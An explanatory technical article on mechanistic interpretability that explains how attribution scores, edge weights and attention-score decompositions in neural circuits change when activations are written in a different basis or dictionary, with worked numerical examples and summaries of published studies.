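# How attribution scores in neural circuits depend on the choice of basis

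## What do attribution scores and edge weights in a circuit measure?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out which parts of a neural network's computation produce which behaviour. They usually present their findings as a circuit, a small part of the network, drawn as a graph, that accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. The nodes are internal parts of the network, and the edges are connections between them. Researchers decide what belongs in the graph by computing attribution scores, which measure how much one part contributed to a chosen output, and edge weights, which measure how much one part contributed to another.

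Researchers use several methods to compute attribution scores and edge weights, and these methods measure slightly different things.

### Inside a transformer

Current large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Any such list that arises partway through the computation is an activation vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, and both blocks add their output to what was already there. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the vector after layer $i$ is

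$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the attention output, $m^{(i)}$ is the MLP output and $r^{(0)}$ is the token's initial vector. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts it into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary; the higher the logit, the more probable the token as the next one.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing, and the blocks affect one another only through what they add to it. Each block takes its input from the stream through a linear map, so multiplying the output weights of an early block by the input weights of a later one gives a "virtual weight" that connects the two directly, however many layers lie between them.

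An attention block has several parallel heads that move information between token positions. For each head, the query and key weights determine an attention pattern $A$, a table of how strongly each position draws on each earlier position. The value and output weights determine what information the head moves. At position $i$, the head adds $\sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$ to the residual stream. With $A$ fixed, this is a linear map. In the running model, $A$ depends nonlinearly on the activations, and much of what edge weights leave out comes from this dependence.

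The MLP works on each position separately. In its simplest form it computes $\sigma(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry of the intermediate vector. Those entries are the neurons. (Many current models use a gated variant, which multiplies two projections of the input together.) The matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the neuron activations to the MLP output, so the two are different vectors, though they are easy to confuse when reading this literature.

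### Bases, privileged and otherwise

Writing a vector as a list of numbers requires a basis, which is a set of directions to measure along. For example, an arrow that reaches 3 units east and 4 units south has coordinates (3, −4) when the axes point east and north. If we turn the axes until the first one lies along the arrow, the coordinates become (5, 0), even though the arrow hasn't moved. A computer stores activations in one particular basis, but an analyst can use another.

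Whether the stored basis matters depends on what the network does next. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard test. If we apply an invertible matrix $M$ to the word embeddings and $M^{-1}$ to the weights that follow, we get an identical model with completely different coordinates, so nothing in the architecture made the old coordinates special.

The test fails for neurons. A common choice of $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces every negative coordinate with zero. In the arrow's original coordinates, ReLU turns (3, −4) into (3, 0). In the turned coordinates, the arrow is (5, 0), and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The two results are different arrows, so the nonlinearity picks out one set of directions. A basis that the architecture picks out in this way is called a privileged basis. As Elhage and colleagues stressed, a privileged basis makes it sensible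 to ask what a single neuron means, but it doesn't make the neuron meaningful.

The transformer architecture gives the residual stream no privileged basis, but training can still favour one. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a model with 1,280 residual-stream coordinates and found that 20 to 60 of them took extreme values in a typical layer. In an arbitrary basis, large values would have been spread over all the coordinates. Yet when they applied a random rotation to all the weights of a version whose normalisation layers treat every direction alike, its performance barely changed. They suspected that the basis came from Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. A follow-up post on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains that if the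 parameters are rotated before training and the rotation is undone afterwards, plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, while Adam gives a different one.

### Why researchers replace neurons with dictionaries

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them less natural as the parts of a circuit. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* trained small networks to store five concepts in two dimensions. The networks stored only the two most important concepts when all five were active most of the time, but stored more than two, with some interference, when each was rarely active.

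If concepts lie along directions that don't match any single neuron, researchers can try to learn those directions from data. A dictionary is a learned list of directions, usually overcomplete, meaning that it has more directions than the activation space has dimensions. Each activation is represented as a sparse sum of these directions, with few nonzero terms. A feature is one of the directions together with its coefficient on a given input. Researchers often call a dictionary a basis too, which is mostly harmless, but a basis in the strict sense gives every vector exactly one set of coordinates, while an overcomplete dictionary allows many. A trained encoder outputs one of these sets, and the resulting sum only approximates the original vector.

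The sparse autoencoder is the plainest kind. For an activation $x$ it computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients $f$. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, put the usual number of features at 16 to 128 times the number of dimensions.

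A transcoder has the same form and a different target: it takes the input of an MLP and predicts that MLP's output. It can therefore stand in for the MLP, where a sparse autoencoder only re-describes a vector. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features computed at one layer contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and of every later one,

$$\hat{m}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} f^{(\ell')},$$

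so one feature can replace a string of near-duplicates in successive layers.

Transcoders only approximate the MLPs they replace. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's commercial model. About 235 features were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. When they replaced all the MLPs at once in a smaller research model, the top next-token prediction matched the original model's on half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy cases. This is impressive for a sparse substitute but still far from reproducing the original model. Arora and colleagues argue for going back to raw neurons, which need no substitute and, with a suitable scoring method, gave them circuits about as small as those built from sparse-autoencoder features.

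### Scoring a part

The most direct score comes from an intervention. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The keys on the cabinet", and on a corrupted one, "The key on the cabinet". Choose a metric $L$, say the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Then run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one internal activation $e$ with the value $e'$ that it had on the corrupted prompt, and let the rest of the computation proceed. This is activation patching, and the score is the change in the metric:

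$$\Delta L = L\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(e = e')\big) - L(x).$$

Some researchers overwrite an activation with zero or with its average over many prompts, and usually call this ablation. Either way, the score measures a contribution relative to a reference value or input.

Patching requires a separate run of the model for every part. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that served for years as the field's test animal, already has 32,491 connections between its heads and MLPs. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a first-order estimate, the activation difference times the gradient:

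$$\Delta L \approx (e' - e)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}.$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every part at once, but the estimate can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared it with true patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were about twice the real effects. Ranking by these estimates still recovered hand-found circuits better, on the whole, than a slower method built on true patching.

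One kind of error is systematic. Suppose the metric rises with an activation up to the value 1 and then stays flat, $L = \min(e, 1)$. Let the clean value be 2 and the reference 0. Patching lowers the metric by 1. The gradient at 2 is zero, so attribution patching gives a score of zero. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, avoids this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the reference $e'$ to the actual value $e$:

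$$\mathrm{IG}_k = (e_k - e'_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_k}\Big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\Big)\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is correct. (The sign is opposite to that of patching because the path starts at the reference.) The scores also add up, meaning that their sum over all coordinates $k$ equals the total effect $L(e) - L(e')$ exactly. Neither patching nor its first-order estimate has this property in general.

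In practice, the integral is approximated by evaluating the gradient at a few points, each of which requires a backward pass. Integrated gradients is still used in 2026, but Arora and colleagues get better results with a newer method called RelP. It multiplies the activation difference by a gradient taken through a version of the model in which the nonlinear factors keep the values they had on the prompt. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations together, which makes the scores add up from layer to layer. On Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, RelP used one backward pass where integrated gradients used ten, and it found better circuits in almost every setting they tried.

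### Scoring a connection

The same idea extends from parts to edges because of the residual stream. The input to any head or MLP $v$ is a sum of the outputs of everything before it, so one can ask what would happen if only the term that came from an earlier part $u$ changed. Write $z_u$ for the output of $u$ on the clean prompt and $z'_u$ for its output on the corrupted one. Edge attribution patching scores the connection as

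$$S(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L,$$

where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the *input* of $v$. A connection scores high when the sender's output changed a lot between the two prompts, and changed in a direction to which the metric is sensitive at the receiver. Syed and colleagues keep the edges with the largest absolute scores and call the result the circuit.

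The flat-gradient problem returns here, and so does its cure. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replaced the single gradient with an average over $m$ inputs blended between the corrupted prompt and the clean one:

$$S_{\mathrm{IG}}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\Big).$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ without a subscript are the token embeddings of the two prompts. Five blends of these embeddings were enough. These methods date from 2023 and 2024 and were applied to coarse components, namely whole heads and MLPs. Most current work on connections between individual features uses attribution graphs.

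### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on one prompt using features and the edge weights between them. Ameisen and colleagues build it from what they call a local replacement model, in which transcoder features replace each MLP. They freeze the attention patterns and the denominators of the normalisation layers at their values on the prompt, then add back the transcoders' errors so that the activations and logits exactly match the original model's on that prompt.

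What remains between one feature and the next is linear, and the weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = d_s^{\top} J\, e_t.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $d_s$ is the direction the source adds to the residual stream, and $e_t$ is the direction along which the target's encoder measures the stream. The matrix $J$ includes every linear route from source to target, through the stream and through the frozen heads. With a cross-layer transcoder, there is one such term for each layer to which the source contributes. Suppose $a_s = 4$, $d_s = (1, 2)$ and $e_t = (0.5, 0.25)$, with no heads between source and target. Then $w = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ and the edge weight is 4.

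The weights of all the edges into a feature sum to its pre-activation, the value before the encoder's nonlinearity, apart from a constant if the encoder has a bias. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends the method to image-generating diffusion models, explains that the method uses the pre-activation because it splits exactly into contributions from its sources and remains informative even when the feature is inactive.

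Edge weights are exact only for the local replacement model, a stand-in that agrees with the original model on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tested how far this agreement extends by disturbing features in both models. The influence of one feature on another, computed from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature in the original model. The two models responded similarly one layer after a disturbance, but the discrepancies compounded over more layers. An edge weight is best treated as a hypothesis about the original model, and a fairly good one when it spans few layers.

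Because the method freezes attention patterns, the graph shows what the heads carried between positions but not why they attended where they did. For example, when the model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the prompt already supplies the N, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by influencing attention patterns, an effect the method can't capture.

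Error nodes in the graph correct for the transcoders' mistakes. Each one represents the difference between an MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops. One measure of how much this limits tracing is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of ending at an error node. On one sample prompt, that share was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with ordinary per-layer ones. In a joint account of the field introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode report that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

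A raw graph may have millions of edges, so researchers prune it. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses a typical method, keeping the 4,096 most influential features and then finding the smallest subgraph that retains 80% of the node influence and 95% of the edge influence.

Researchers outside the laboratory that introduced these graphs now use them too. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, released open software that trained a cross-layer transcoder for a one-billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours on eight processors. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, drew graphs for open models in the Qwen-3 family with up to 14 billion parameters. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model had active features for "accountant", with edges to features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the model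 worse at choosing "an", which supported the link shown in the graph in this case.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Scores rank the parts, but a separate test has to show that the chosen parts do the job. Let $m(C)$ be the metric when a circuit $C$ runs normally and everything outside it sits at a reference value, $m(M)$ the metric of the whole model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the metric with every part at its reference value. With $\bar{C}$ for everything outside the circuit, Arora and colleagues define

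$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Faithfulness is how much of the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is removed, and completeness is how much remains when the circuit is removed. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, which takes some getting used to. Say the whole model has a logit difference of 4.5 and the fully ablated model 0.5. A circuit that reaches 4.1 alone has faithfulness 0.9. If the model still manages 1.3 without the circuit, completeness is 0.2, and some other part of the network can do a fifth of the work. Faithfulness alone would have missed that. (The attribution literature also uses "completeness" for adding up, and Ameisen and colleagues have a "completeness score" for graphs that is a third thing again.)

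Even if a circuit closely matches one found earlier, we still need to measure how much of the model's behaviour it preserves. Hanna and colleagues found that two methods could both recover most of the parts of a known circuit and yet produce circuits that preserved different amounts of the behaviour.

To calculate any of the numbers above, an analyst must first choose which parts to divide the network into, such as heads, neurons, residual-stream coordinates or the features of a particular dictionary. The network computes the same output whichever parts the analyst chooses. This raises the question of how much of a circuit comes from the network and how much from that choice.

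## Which scores change when activations are written in another basis?

Most attribution scores multiply how far an activation moved by how strongly the output responds to that movement. A new basis changes both factors. These changes cancel when the products are summed over the whole vector, so the total stays the same, but the scores of individual coordinates generally change.

### How activations and gradients transform

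Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries, and let $f(x)$ be the output that the rest of the network computes from it, such as a logit difference. An invertible matrix $A$ gives new coordinates $x' = Ax$. The network hasn't changed, so in the new coordinates the output is $f'(x') = f(A^{-1}x')$. When the activation changes by $\delta$, its new coordinates change by $A\delta$. The chain rule gives the new gradient, which involves the inverse transpose of $A$:

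$$\delta' = A\delta, \qquad g' = A^{-\top} g.$$

Multiplying the two gives

$$g'^{\top}\delta' = g^{\top}A^{-1}A\,\delta = g^{\top}\delta.$$

The attribution-patching estimate for the whole vector is $g^\top\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient and $\delta$ is the change in activations. This estimate is the same in every basis, but the share of each coordinate generally is not. Coordinate $k$ contributes $g_k\delta_k$ in the original basis and $(A^{-\top}g)_k\,(A\delta)_k$ in the basis given by an invertible matrix $A$, because $A$ and its inverse generally don't cancel within a single coordinate.

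Take $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ and raise both inputs by 1, so that the output rises by 4. Three choices of coordinates give three different accounts of where the 4 came from:

| Coordinates | Change | Gradient | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$ | $\sqrt2$, 0 | $2\sqrt2$, $\sqrt2$ | 4, 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2-2x_1$ | 1, −1 | 5, 1 | 5, −1 |

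A coordinate's score can change even when only another coordinate is redefined. In the last row, the first coordinate is still $x_1$ and still rises by 1, but its share goes from 3 to 5 because the other coordinate is now $x_2 - 2x_1$. The partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ holds that other coordinate fixed, so raising $x_1$ by 1 also raises $x_2$ by 2, which adds 2 to the output.

Each coordinate involves two directions. We measure the activation along the corresponding row of $A$, and the activation moves along the corresponding column of $A^{-1}$ when only that coordinate changes. In a basis of perpendicular unit vectors, these directions are the same, and the share of a direction $u$ is $(u^{\top}\delta)(u^{\top}g)$, regardless of the other basis directions. In other bases, the share also depends on those other directions.

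The choice of scoring method doesn't affect the scores in this example. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) includes a proof that gradient times input, integrated gradients and deletion all give a direction the same score when the output is linear. In a nonlinear network, integrated gradients follows the same transformation rules with the average gradient in place of $g$, because a linear change of coordinates keeps a straight path straight. Activation patching gives the same result in every basis when it overwrites the whole vector, but when it overwrites only one coordinate, the basis determines the direction in which the activation moves.

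### Rescaling, permutation and rotation

Rescaling a coordinate doesn't change its share, which is the product of its change and its gradient. If we measure $x_1$ in units a tenth as large, its change becomes ten times bigger and its gradient ten times smaller. The gradient alone depends on the units, so a ranking of parts by raw gradient size can change with them. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) extends the comparison to networks whose weights have been rewritten, where scores that multiply a weight by its gradient stay the same if two factors are rescaled reciprocally but can change if their coordinates are mixed in a general way.

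Permuting the coordinates only reorders the scores. A rotation can change the scores themselves because it mixes coordinates, as in the second row of the table, where one coordinate accounts for the whole effect. Apart from permutations and rescalings (including changes of sign), every invertible change of basis alters the shares for some activation change and gradient.

Calculating the shares in another basis requires the activation change and the gradient separately, so an analyst can't work them out from a published list of scores alone. For example, applying the rotation from the table to the old shares, (3, 1), gives roughly (2.83, 1.41), but the correct new shares are (4, 0).

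Scheffel and Sihag (2026), in *Covariance Eigenspace Provides Latent Attribution of Longitudinal Effects in Brain Age Gap*, measured how much scores can change between bases in a trained network. Their network predicts a person's age from the thickness of 68 regions of the cortex. Among 464 people with mild cognitive impairment, the gap between predicted and actual age grew 0.375 years per year faster in those with amyloid deposits in the brain. Scheffel and Sihag used integrated gradients to attribute this difference in growth rate to individual regions and to eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. No single region accounted for more than 7.7% of the difference, while the leading eigenvector, a pattern of thickness across all the regions, accounted for 83.2%.

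Both lists add up to 0.375, apart from a tiny numerical error. Scheffel and Sihag then kept only the leading eigenvector's component of each scan, which preserved a difference of 0.296. Removing that component instead left a difference of 0.062. This is good evidence that the network relies on the pattern, and it might do so because its filters rescale projections onto these eigenvectors. The regional scores divide the total just as correctly, but they measure the contributions of individual regions, and the effect is spread across many of them.

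The combined share of a subspace also doesn't change if we rotate the axes within it and leave the perpendicular directions alone. Scheffel and Sihag used this property to report a single combined share for eigenvectors 2 to 68, many of which had eigenvalues so close together that a slightly different sample could have rotated them.

### Almost any list of shares is possible

The examples so far might suggest that a change of basis moves the shares around within limits. Without a restriction on $A$, there are no limits except the total. Suppose there are at least two dimensions, neither $\delta$ nor $g$ is zero, and we want shares $s_1,\dots,s_n$ that are not all zero and sum to $g^{\top}\delta$. Choose the new change and the new gradient to be

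$$\delta' = (1,\dots,1), \qquad g' = (s_1,\dots,s_n).$$

Their coordinate-wise products are the shares we want. It remains to find an invertible $A$ with $A\delta = \delta'$ and $A^{\top}g' = g$.

If the total isn't zero, $\delta$ lies outside the set of vectors $v$ with $g^{\top}v = 0$, and $\delta'$ lies outside the corresponding set for $g'$. Both sets have $n-1$ dimensions. Let $A$ send $\delta$ to $\delta'$, and any basis of the first set to any basis of the second. Then $g'^{\top}A$ and $g^{\top}$ both give the total on $\delta$ and zero on the first set. Since $\delta$ and the first set span the whole space, the two functions are equal, which is the second condition. If the total is zero, $\delta$ and $\delta'$ lie inside the two sets. We can then choose bases of the sets that start with $\delta$ and $\delta'$, and let $A$ send the first basis to the second and some vector $w$ with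 $g^{\top}w = 1$ to some $w'$ with $g'^{\top}w' = 1$.

For instance, the coordinates $6.75x_1 - 5.75x_2$ and $7x_1 - 6x_2$ turn the shares of the running example into 100 and −96. Both coordinates rise by 1, and

$$100(6.75x_1 - 5.75x_2) - 96(7x_1 - 6x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2.$$

Few people would choose these coordinates. They measure almost the same thing, and the large shares come from their nearly cancelling each other.

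Averaging scores over many prompts makes them more stable but no less dependent on the basis. The shares are the diagonal entries of the matrix $M = \delta g^{\top}$, and their sum is the total. A change of basis turns $M$ into $AMA^{-1}$, and it transforms the average of $M$ over a dataset in the same way. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, a suitable invertible $A$ can give the averaged matrix any diagonal with the same sum, unless that matrix is a multiple of the identity.

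Restricting $A$ to rotations limits how much the scores can change. In the running example, if we turn the axes by an angle $\theta$, the first coordinate's share is $2 + \cos 2\theta + 2\sin 2\theta$, which stays between about −0.24 and 4.24. This restriction is arguably justified in the residual stream, because the normalisation layers divide by a vector's length, which rotations preserve.

In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) made use of the remaining freedom. They inserted a rotation and its inverse into image classifiers, which left the output unchanged, and searched for the direction with the largest average share. This direction is the leading eigenvector of the average of $ac^{\top} + ca^{\top}$, where $a$ is the activation and $c$ is the network's response to it.

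A large share for that direction is expected, because the method maximises it. The researchers therefore ran a separate test, removing image patches in order of relevance and measuring the area under the curve of the class score. A lower value means that the explanation ranked the important patches earlier. On one classifier, explanations through the chosen direction scored 5.36, against 9.28 for a random direction and 5.97 for the full activation. So a basis chosen to concentrate the shares can also give a more useful explanation.

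Another approach is to define the basis by a rule that gives the same directions whatever coordinates the analyst starts from. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes an "interaction basis" with this property. The method first whitens the activations, making them uncorrelated and equal in variance, and then takes the eigenvectors of a matrix built from gradients. The result is unique up to reflections unless two eigenvalues are equal. Ordinary principal component analysis lacks this property, because stretching one axis can change which direction has the most variance. A rule like this makes the scores reproducible, but analysts still have to justify choosing it.

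### Edges depend on two bases

A connection between two parts has a basis at each end. Suppose a matrix $W$ takes the source's activation to its contribution at the target, so that the entry in row $t$ and column $s$ is the weight of the edge from coordinate $s$ to coordinate $t$. If $A$ changes the source coordinates and $B$ changes the target coordinates, the edge matrix becomes

$$W' = BWA^{-1}.$$

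*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) gives this rule for connections between whole heads and MLPs. Its edge maps are exactly linear because its small transformers have no normalisation layers. In an ordinary transformer, the same map holds only up to a rescaling that depends on the input.

Consider

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A graph of this connection has four edges, with weights 2, 1, 1 and 2. If we use the coordinates $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$ at both ends, the matrix becomes diagonal, and the graph has two edges, with weights 3 and 1. The first graph connects every input to every output, while the second has two separate channels. Whether a circuit is sparse therefore depends on the basis as well as the network.

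Which properties $W$ keeps depends on which basis changes we allow. If the source and target bases can change independently by any invertible matrices, $W$ keeps only its rank. For example, $A = I$ and $B = W^{-1}$ turn any invertible $W$ into the identity. If both changes are rotations, $W$ also keeps its singular values. If the source and target share one set of coordinates, as two points in the residual stream can, then $B = A$ and $W$ keeps its eigenvalues.

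Writing the stream in another basis doesn't change the feature-to-feature edges in an attribution graph, provided that the feature directions are converted along with everything else. In the earlier example, a source feature with activation 4 adds the direction (1, 2) to the stream and the target's encoder measures along (0.5, 0.25), which gives an edge weight of 4. If the stream's first axis is stretched tenfold, the source direction becomes (10, 2), the encoder direction becomes (0.05, 0.25), and the edge weight is still 4.

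Replacing the features does change the graph. A new upstream dictionary divides a target feature's pre-activation differently among the incoming edges. The sum of those edges, including the ones from error nodes, stays the same because the pre-activation depends only on the residual stream and the target's encoder.

### Attention scores as sums over pairs of features

The attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* treat attention patterns as given. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap with query-key attribution. Before the softmax that turns scores into an attention pattern, a head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying the activation at the attending token (the query), a matrix $W_{QK}$, and the activation at the attended token (the key). If we write both activations as sums of dictionary features, the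 score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k = \sum_i\sum_j a_i b_j\; d_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,d_j + \text{terms with biases and errors}.$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the feature activations at the query and the key, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the feature directions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the same expansion to separate the weight term, $d_i^{\top}W_{QK}d_j$, from the activations that determine when each pair of features contributes.

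An attention score is the sum of one term for each pair of query and key coordinates. Changing the basis can change the terms but not their sum. For example, let the query and the key both be (1, 1), and let $W_{QK}$ be the matrix from the edge example. In the original coordinates, the four terms are 2, 1, 1 and 2. In the rotated coordinates, one term is 6 and the other three are 0.

Kamath and colleagues used the method to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The important heads appeared to attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle name features from the key side of those heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally". The test shows that this change to the activation matters, but not that the model's computation is divided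 into these feature pairs, since the same change can be written in any other basis.

The method also explains scores more directly than it explains attention. Softmax normalizes scores across tokens, so a head may attend to one token because the others scored low. In many current models, rotary position embeddings add a further complication because they make the query and key maps depend on token position.

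A different choice of basis comes from the head's own weights. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, asked whether some change of basis would reduce an attention score to a few terms. They used the singular vectors of $W_{QK}$, which pair each query direction with one key direction:

$$x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k = \sum_k (x_q^{\top}u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^{\top}x_k).$$

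In GPT-2 small this leaves at most 64 terms. Franco and Crovella tested the decomposition on sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, and then have John hand something over, so the model should supply "Mary" as the recipient. They set aside the largest group of terms that summed to zero or less, and typically had 20 or fewer left, often only 2 or 3. The discarded terms weren't necessarily small, since some of them cancelled one another, so the count makes the decomposition look a little sparser than it is. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) builds on this decomposition to trace circuits for individual prompts.

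*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) offers evidence that the sparsity is a fact about the model, not just a result of picking a convenient basis. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, the relevant heads typically needed only one to four singular vectors by the end of training, and more at the start. The largest terms often belonged to the smallest singular values, so a few dominant singular values can't explain the result. Randomly rotating the singular vectors removed the sparsity, but it also changed $W_{QK}$ itself, so this control compares the trained head with a scrambled one. It supports the view that trained heads line up with the activations they receive, but it doesn't show how the original score would divide in a randomly chosen basis.

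Singular vectors also depend on how length is measured. $W_{QK}$ takes an activation on each side, so changing the residual stream's coordinates from $x$ to $Ax$ turns it into $A^{-\top}W_{QK}A^{-1}$. If $A$ is a rotation, the new singular vectors are the old ones rotated by $A$, but this generally fails if $A$ stretches some directions more than others.

The same caution applies to a check that Kamath and colleagues made without using their features. They had found heads that respond when a statement matches a fact, as in "yellow" and "banana", and others that respond to a mismatch. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ were mostly positive for the first group and mostly negative for the second, but these eigenvalues change when we stretch the axes. The numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues of the symmetric part of $W_{QK}$ don't change under any invertible $A$, so comparing those numbers would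 be a safer test.

Analysts can also group the terms into subspaces, but if the subspaces overlap, they must choose which comes first. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, divided attention scores in Llama 3.1 8B among a subspace for an item's position in a list, a subspace for its identity, and a remainder. They removed the position subspace first because it was smaller, and noted that any overlap counts towards whichever subspace comes first. For example, suppose the query is (2, 0) and the key is (1, 0), so the score is 2, and the subspaces are the horizontal axis and the diagonal. The horizontal axis gets the full 2 if it comes first, but each subspace gets 1 if the diagonal comes first.

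### When a dictionary has more directions than dimensions

Three directions in a plane are enough to show how an overcomplete dictionary allows many lists of coefficients for one activation. Take $d_1 = (1,0)$, $d_2 = (0,1)$ and $d_3 = (1,1)$. For any number $t$,

$$(1,1) = (1-t)\,d_1 + (1-t)\,d_2 + t\,d_3.$$

With $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ and a reference of zero, the three features' scores are $3(1-t)$, $1-t$ and $4t$. They are 3, 1 and 0 at $t=0$, 1.5, 0.5 and 2 at $t=\tfrac12$, and 0, 0 and 4 at $t=1$. Changing $t$ changes only the coefficients. The network, activation and dictionary stay the same, and the scores always sum to 4. A dictionary with 16 times as many directions as dimensions leaves at least 15 free parameters per dimension, before any requirement that the coefficients be sparse or non-negative.

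Sparsity narrows the choice of coefficients but doesn't always settle it. For the activation (1, 1), the sparsest choice is $t=1$, with one active feature. For (2, 1), both $2d_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 + d_3$ use two features. The first gives scores of 6, 1 and 0, and the second gives 3, 0 and 4. A penalty on the number of active features is the same for both, but a penalty on the size of the coefficients is lower for the second, even after we scale $d_3$ to unit length. Since the encoder determines the coefficients, a feature's score depends on the encoder's training as well as on the dictionary's directions. The rules for invertible matrices apply to a pair of dictionaries only if an invertible linear map connects their coefficients, which training doesn't guarantee.

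### Which published claims depend on the basis?

Claims about whole heads and whole MLPs mostly concern totals that do not change with the basis. Edge attribution patching, for example, scores a connection with a product of whole vectors, which is the same in any stream coordinates. Tan and colleagues' method also selects connections between whole components, but its graph network takes raw vectors as input and could learn to depend on the coordinates. All these scores still depend on the metric and the reference. They are also coarse, since a large component has many unrelated functions, which is partly why Ameisen and colleagues moved to features.

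Claims about neurons, features and the edges between them depend on the basis. Arora and colleagues report that a circuit of about 100 MLP neurons can control subject-verb agreement, but a rotation could spread the same effect over thousands of coordinates. The count still means more than one in an arbitrary basis would, because the neuron basis is privileged. Similarly, Hanna and Ameisen found an edge in Qwen-3 from an "accountant" feature to features that promote "an", and that edge depends on the dictionary that supplied the features.

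Some scores for whole components, such as attention heads, still depend on the basis. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) examines how a model gets from a cluster of features for "large" to the output "small", and reports that five key-query pairs in the attention layers account for 80% of the absolute attribution. In the running example, the signed total is 4 in every basis, but the absolute total is 4 for the shares (3, 1), 6 for (5, −1) and 196 for (100, −96). A head's percentage of absolute attribution can therefore change with the dictionary. A signed sum over every feature and error term passing through the head would not change, but a sum over one cluster of features depends on the dictionary that defined the cluster.

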